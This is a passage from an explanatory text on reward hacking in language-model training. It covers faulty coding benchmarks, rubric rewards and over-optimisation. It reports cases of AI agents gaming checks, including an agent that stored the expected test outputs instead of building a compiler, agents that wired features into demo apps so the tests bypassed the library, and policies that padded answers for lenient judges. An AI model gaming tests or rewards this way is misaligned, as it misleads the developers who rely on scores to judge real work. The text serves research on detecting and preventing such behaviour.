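It also matters whether the errors follow a pattern. A policy can learn to produce wrong solutions that always pass, like the stored answers in the booking task, but it can't exploit random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by flipping test results at random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false positives, unlike random ones, could make training collapse. Gaps in real test suites are systematic because a missing check lets through the same mistake in every rollout, so the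 results on random errors offer only limited reassurance.

### The cost of over-strict tests

Adding tests can reduce false positives, but a new test can also reject valid solutions. Suppose eight rollouts on the diagram task include four correct fixes, and only one of these happens to name its function `get_annotation`, as the new test requires. Only that rollout earns the reward, so the update discourages the other three correct fixes as much as the four failures, and the policy learns to guess function names.

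Rejecting correct attempts also increases the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong. In the example with 10 percent correct attempts, tests that reject half of the correct ones would reward 50 correct and 45 wrong attempts, raising the wrong share from 31 to 47 percent.

Over-strict tests can favour a model that remembers a leaked solution, because a model that has seen the original fix has a much better chance of meeting an unstated requirement. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter that the instruction never clearly asks for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled which software release introduced that parameter.

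SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's 2026 audit covered the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. OpenAI judged 59.4 percent of the 138 to be seriously flawed. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5 percent of the 138 and checked for functions that the instruction never mentioned in 18.8 percent. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

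Because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, the 59.4 percent is weak evidence about the other 362. The roughly 82 flawed problems mean that at least about 16 percent of the whole benchmark is flawed. The audit was also more likely to find over-strict tests, which cause failures, than over-lenient ones, many of which would be among the problems that models appear to solve.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each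 flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

The two groups differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the count leaves out any faults the filter missed. OpenAI did the audit itself, and no independent group has checked its verdicts.

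The LessWrong post appeared before this second audit and used a random sample of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. It describes excessive leniency as the most common fault in the tests, and quotes the language model Claude's analysis of individual tasks. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. These informal reviews support the view that SWE-bench Pro has many faulty tasks, but they don't confirm OpenAI's verdicts on particular ones.

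The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed some of them, either because weak tests accepted incomplete work or because it guessed or remembered unstated details.

### Filtering and repairing training tasks

Training sets contain many more tasks than these benchmarks, so having several engineers review each one would be very expensive. The Qwen Team instead built a judge, a language model that can browse the repository, run commands and read the tests. It labels each task on whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match the instruction.

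The team compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' positive labels that the judge also gave. With a few worked examples, the reference fix and a majority vote over three runs, the judge reached 100 percent precision and 83 percent recall on clarity, and 76 percent precision and 87 percent recall on whether the tests matched the instruction. Judging the match is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests cover. Without the reference fix, its recall on the match was 79 percent.

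The Qwen Team applied the judge to another task collection and found that low-quality tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks its model never solved than of those it often solved. This matters because developers tend to read a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty. The team then trained an internal model with and without the filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team reports these results as training curves and doesn't state the size of the gains.

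Zhang and colleagues examined the same pattern more closely. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate every check in the tests that fail before the reference fix and pass after it, across 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. When either model flagged a check as possibly too strict, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix on the flagged detail. The researchers counted the check as too strict only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that the models judged reasonable. By this method, 55 percent of the tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. In a sample with fewer unsolved tasks, the share was 74 percent for tasks that the small model never solved in eight attempts and 20 percent for those it sometimes solved.

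Language models still decided which alternative fixes were reasonable. When two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the verdicts, they agreed that 33 of 45 flagged checks depended on details that neither the issue nor the repository determined. As further evidence, the model passed repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times out of eight after the researchers added the missing requirements to the instructions. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven. However, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met the researchers' standards.

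To see whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues trained the small model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty, with three runs on each set. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Few of the audited tasks had rewritten instructions, so the gain came mainly from replacing faulty tasks with sound ones.

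A simpler pass-rate filter, which only dropped tasks that the policy never solved, did not improve the average score on the two benchmarks. Faulty tasks that the policy never solves waste computing time but hardly affect what it learns, because every rollout scores 0. The harm comes from faulty tasks that the policy sometimes solves, which a pass-rate filter keeps. These tasks made up a fifth of the groups of rollouts that the model learned from.

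Reducing false positives had less effect. Zhang and colleagues turned their scripts into 493 new tests, keeping only those that accepted the reference fix and every patch not already labelled a false positive. This made the tests less likely to reject valid work. They caught about a quarter of the known false positives, and training with them made no detectable difference to the final scores. Because the other three-quarters still passed, this is only weak evidence that false positives don't matter. The benchmarks also include lenient tests, which could hide an improvement.

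Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, are more positive about stronger tests. They started with 17,861 tasks from three collections that had all passed the fail-before, pass-after check. A language model with access to the tests and the reference fix wrote plausible wrong patches and ran them through the training grader. On 5,351 tasks, or 30 percent, such a patch earned full reward. Liu and colleagues strengthened tests in this group, which recovered tasks they would otherwise have discarded. They report that training on the recovered tasks improved scores on new problems, although the policy appeared to master fewer of its training tasks. They also rewrote 1,233 issues to state what the tests already required. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment did not recover tasks this way, note that *Arctic-SWE*'s comparisons rest on single runs.

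### What held-out tests reveal

A test is held out only if it affects neither the reward nor the choice between versions of a program. Training can fit the tests that determine the reward, even if the policy never sees their code.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used this approach on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written description and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test could require all three in one query. The description already called for such combinations, so the hidden tests added no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues measured

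gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

The agents repeatedly revised their programs against the visible tests, and a search procedure chose which versions to develop or keep. The models themselves weren't trained, but this process also favours programs that exploit the tests.

Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had some gap. Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only part of the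 variation (R² = 0.21).

In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table for its higher visible score.

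Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest programmer of limited skill would also show a gap. By their count, deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that worked alone but not together. They also used a standard suite of over 900 C programs to test a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. The compiler's builders had used a suite that contained only valid programs, and it showed a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject.

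Adding combined features to the visible tests had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. Better tests seem to help most when the agent can already do the work and lacks only an incentive to do it.

In *Building to the Test* (2026), Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz describe a different failure, in which the tests were accurate but ran on the wrong part of the product. They asked two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recreate an interactive data table as a library, a package of code that other programmers can reuse. The 222 tests operated the table in a web browser. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a small demonstration application, which the agents were free to build themselves.

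In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but couldn't read the test code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and its library scored 161.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demonstrations used the libraries for four functions, including sorting and selecting rows. In seven of the twelve runs with access to the tests (two of Claude's six and five of GPT's six), the agent had written at least one of these functions directly into the demonstration, leaving the library's version unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one of the GPT runs, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When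 they did the same in a Claude run whose demonstration used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The agents earned near-perfect scores in a way that defeated the purpose of the task, which was to produce a reusable library. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library would pass every test. The experiment covers one task, with three runs for each combination of agent and condition, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it does suggest a fix. For runs in which the agents had no access to the tests, Ma and colleagues wrote their own small application around each delivered library and ran the tests through it. Scoring every run this way would have made the results depend on the library.

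## Writing rubrics for work that tests cannot check

A program can't check whether a reply to a worried parent gives good medical advice. For open-ended work like this, designers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A language model then judges which criteria an answer meets.

Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let the verdict sᵢ be 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is the normalised weighted sum

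R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ),

which runs from 0 to 1. A criterion can also describe a fault, such as recommending a needless test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the weight of such a criterion when an answer avoids the fault. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts it when an answer commits the fault.

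Designers can see from the verdicts on each criterion why an answer scored well, which they couldn't learn from a single overall mark. But because the formula adds up the criteria, an answer that misses one can make up for it by meeting others.

### When easy criteria outweigh the critical one

Suppose a user describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm. The critical criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance at once, has weight 4. Six easy criteria, such as listing possible causes, suggesting questions for a doctor and adding a disclaimer, have weight 1 each.

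Suppose a user needs an ambulance, and a rubric gives 4 points for telling them to call one and 1 point for each of six easy criteria. An answer that advises rest but meets all six easy criteria scores 0.6. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance and meets one easy criterion scores 0.5. If these are the only two rollouts in a group, the average is 0.55, so the update reinforces the dangerous answer and discourages the right one. If the easy criteria count only when the critical one is met, the scores become 0 and 0.5, and the update reinforces the right answer.

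Raising the critical weight above 6 would also score every right answer above every wrong one, but that doesn't help if the policy hardly ever makes the right decision. When all eight rollouts in a group miss the critical criterion, their scores differ only on the easy criteria, so the update reinforces whichever answer meets the most of those, whatever the critical weight. If the easy criteria earn points only when the critical one is met, all eight score 0 and the update reinforces none of them.

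### Misread criteria and missing criteria

A bad answer can score well because the judge misreads a criterion, or because the rubric has no criterion for what is wrong with the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two causes separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

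A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose grades did not affect training, then graded the answers on the same rubrics. Since the answers, rubrics and formula were identical, any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's came from the judging. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical verdicts and 76 percent of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

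Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the cheap judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The starting levels may be high partly because a verdict that flips by mistake also counts as newly credited, so the rise is more informative than the level. In medicine, the share also rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

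The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer didn't say. In the other 29 percent, the judge accepted a related idea or the general topic instead of the exact claim. The cheap judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that each criterion should require one thing and state exactly what the answer must say, although the study didn't test rewritten criteria.

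These figures rest on the assumption that the panel is more reliable than the training judges. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, in the same range as the panel members, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave in its training runs.

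HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians and graded here by GPT-4.1, provides separate evidence that the weaker judge did harm. The model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept its gain to the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. It tracked the panel's scores in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the cheap-judge runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

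A better judge can't make up for a missing criterion. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when it applied the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

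Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent rewarded accuracy or avoiding faults. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6 percent of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5 percent, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly. This is only a correlation, and part of the reversal may come from the instructions for judging without a rubric, which included conciseness among the qualities to score and told the judges to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one.

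A reward can also favour a surface feature that a policy can add to almost any answer without improving it. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that a reward for a persona had favoured mentions of goblins.

### Changing how criteria earn credit

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation for the reversal: the weighted sum itself causes much of the damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored the model in two ways. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind of score papers usually report. Appropriateness is its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

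Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model's 10,900-character reply met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which was that the referral must not be buried in text.

The proposed repair, ProRubric, sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer commits a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. A language model does the grouping once, before training.

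Grouping criteria changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose a group of four equal criteria carries 40 percent of the total weight. Under a weighted sum, meeting one of them always adds 0.1. Under ProRubric, it adds on average 0.4 times the chance that the answer meets the other three. If the policy meets each of those three 90 percent of the time, independently, the gain is 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29. If it meets each only 30 percent of the time, the gain is about 0.01, so the policy gains little from meeting one easy criterion in isolation.

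The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
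| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Heavier weights and shorter answers made almost no difference, but grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric. The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding each criterion separately, and requiring all of them to hold may be unnecessary. In science, however, grouping alone recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

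The researchers could also see the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item without discussing it lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

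After training with ProRubric, the model still scores 17 points lower on appropriateness than it did before training. This is partly because ProRubric adds the group scores together, so a policy can still make up for a low score in one group with a high score in another. Its judge also gives a single verdict for each group, which turns every group into a criterion with several parts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, judges often credited such criteria when an answer met only some of the parts.

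Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate answers that had scored well on rubrics, raised its appropriateness to 66.3. Fine-tuned models also improved on the writing and dialogue benchmarks, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but drops a random share of the criteria at each training step, usually 30 or 50 percent, and scores every rollout for the prompt on those that remain. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized" then earns nothing for the summary whenever that criterion is dropped.

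Repeated criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria from a rubric. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called block dropout therefore drops criteria with similar wording together.

Dropout doesn't solve the chest-pain problem. The paper shows that, before the algorithm rescales the score differences within a group, dropout shrinks them all by the same proportion on average, so the dangerous answer keeps its lead. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavy criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they describe this only as an intuition.

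They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to separate test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than GPT-4o-mini and costs about twenty times as much. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The same divergence occurs when learned reward models are over-optimised.

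Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The peaks barely improved, so dropout mainly slows the decline. Stopping the ordinary runs at their peaks would have given higher scores, 31.2 and 67.5, but finding the peak requires a signal that the training judge doesn't provide. In a comparison on the medical data, giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most did worse than using the ordinary rubric.

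Almost all these results come from single training runs. The one exception is a 4-billion-parameter medical model trained with half its criteria dropped, which scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Improvements of two or three points could therefore be due to chance, although the larger gains in science are harder to explain that way.

### Repairing the criteria themselves

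Neither method adds anything missing from the rubric, except for ProRubric's failure clauses. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such omissions before training. In its example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor system starts with a rubric written by a language model. An attacking model writes an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious defect. The grader confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the defective answer loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds, or until three in a row produce no accepted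 revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine benchmark sets of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8 percent when it wrote answers without trying to include a defect. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

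The gains in training were less even. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 queries, with GPT-4.1 as the final judge. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers, it raised the length-adjusted win rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, compared with 22.8 for the best competing method. For Qwen3-4B, its lead over the best competitor was only 0.3 points. The researchers treat the gains that remain after adjusting for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

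A repaired rubric can still fail if the judge gives credit for content the answer lacks. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested this on 1,000 answers that a judge had credited on a criterion. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required and leave only the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 93.1 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0 percent.

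MetaRubric has the judge score each criterion from 0 to 1 on three questions: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores, so if the judge gives 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for presence, it earns at most 0.1. A small model also reads the answer and takes a multiple-choice quiz on the facts the answer should contain, and its quiz result forms part of the reward.

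After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. It also rewrites unclear criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a rewrite only if the new wording preserves the original meaning and brings grades on held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel.

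Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with ordinary training on a fixed rubric. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with expert answers, rose by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three small models. Much of that gain did not require the new rubric method, since the best of three other training algorithms came within 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points of MetaRubric. Each result comes from a single run.

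Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-4B from the start on MetaRubric's final rubric. The model scored 9.0 on the harder part of HealthBench, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training on the original rubric. They suggest that rubric changes help most when they match the policy's current mistakes. If so, developers wouldn't get the same benefit by reusing the final rubric.

Most of the evidence for these four repairs comes from other judges. The main exceptions are tests with answer keys. MetaRubric's PubMedQA scores rest on expert labels, and ProRubric also reports results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On MedQA, the 4-billion-parameter ProRubric model scored about the same as the untrained model (65.1 against 65.2), while the model trained on the weighted sum lost 2.6 points. But choosing the right option in an exam is a different task from giving a patient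 clear advice.

For written answers, physicians supplied the criteria behind ProRubric's appropriateness scores, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. It agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as an average physician did, scoring 0.62 to the physician's 0.65 on a version of F1. When judges had no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to ProRubric's trained model in 33 percent of the medical comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80 percent. The dropout study also used physicians' criteria for its medical tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied them. RubricArmor's training results depend on GPT-4.1.

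### Judging a web page by using it

A judge can run software, but it has only the text to go on when it scores medical advice. *The Verification Horizon* describes rubrics for web pages that cover function, appearance, layout and ease of use. A policy can exploit a judge that scores the source code by writing longer code to get a higher score.

The Qwen Team therefore built an interactive judge, a language model that opens the finished page in a live browser, uses it as a user would and scores the results. Suppose a rubric requires a filter for a list of products. A judge that only reads the code might give credit for a long, plausible filter function, but the interactive judge can select a category and check whether the list changes. The team reports that this makes the judge resistant to the length exploit. However, the judge can score only behaviour that its own actions trigger, so a broken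 feature it never tries won't lower the score.

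## Limiting how hard a reward is optimised

When designers run out of expert labels, money or ideas for new tests, they can't improve a proxy any further, but they can still limit how hard training optimises it. To set that limit, they need to know when further optimisation starts to do harm.

### The over-optimisation curve

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this by using the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They labelled pairs of answers by which one the gold model scored higher, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

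They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which samples n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives,

where π(y) is the probability of answer y under the optimised policy and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The unit is the nat. If every answer the policy gives is ten times as likely as before, the KL is log 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers moves the policy about 5.9 nats.

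With d as the square root of the KL, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores, measured relative to the starting model:

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. One example is best-of-n selection with α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| d | KL in nats | True reward |
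|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to the starting model's level by d = 10. With these round numbers, the peak is far beyond what a developer could reach, since a KL of 25 nats would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers. The experiment stopped at n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using data up to n = 1,000, so the larger run tested its predictions on new data.

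Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before true reward began to fall. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

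Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces kinds of answer that were absent from the proxy's training data. If the proxy's only error were independent, normally distributed noise, true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Their gold model leaves out another source of error, the difference between what human raters choose and what people want.

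### Does the curve hold for newer models?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality with rubric rewards.

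In the largest recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy size, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation between proxies, but plain log M explained 99.0 percent. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits were looser, and log M did slightly better for that size.

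Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget of around log(pM). If pM is 1,000, that is 6.9 nats. Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 nats more. Designers can't read p off their data, so the rule is more useful for scaling a budget that already works than for choosing a first one.

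The study supports the idea that data limits how far a proxy can usefully be optimised, but it didn't test the 2022 formula. It selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and it used no human ratings.

Optimising an imperfect proxy harder doesn't always lower true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a proof that true reward rises and then falls for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the proof's conditions also allow true reward to keep rising, to fall from the start, or to fall and then recover. For example, it keeps rising if the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, because the best answer still scores highest. Designers therefore have to measure how true reward changes as they optimise their own proxy,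 and can't assume that it will peak where it did in 2022.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common limit is a penalty on the KL. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer scores 3 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, when λ = 1, and by e⁶, or about 400, when λ = 0.5.

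A KL penalty also limits real improvement, because it heavily penalises the model for learning to do things the starting model almost never does, whether those are new exploits or new skills.

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. At a given KL, training with the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

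Early stopping is simpler, but it requires a measure of quality that training doesn't optimise, and it gives up whatever the policy would have learned later. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on rewards from models that interpret images, describes cases where overall task success rises while one kind of failure becomes more common. A designer who stops at the peak of overall success would miss this, so the designer should also measure known failures separately.

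A lot can go wrong even when KL is small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning scored 50 percent on 84 held-out questions after 15 training steps and 33 percent after 45, while its logged KL was still below 0.01 nats. By the end of training, its answers to a set of 320 questions were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points. Training software often logs KL per token (a word or part of a word), and if it did so here, the KL for a whole answer would be much larger. Even so, a designer who watched only the logged KL would have had little warning of the drop in accuracy.

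Developers can also pause training, collect new labels on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Under the 2022 formula, splitting a distance d into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final true reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, training to d = 5 gives a true reward of about 1.0 in one stage and 4.4 in four. This calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

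### When a KL penalty can fail completely

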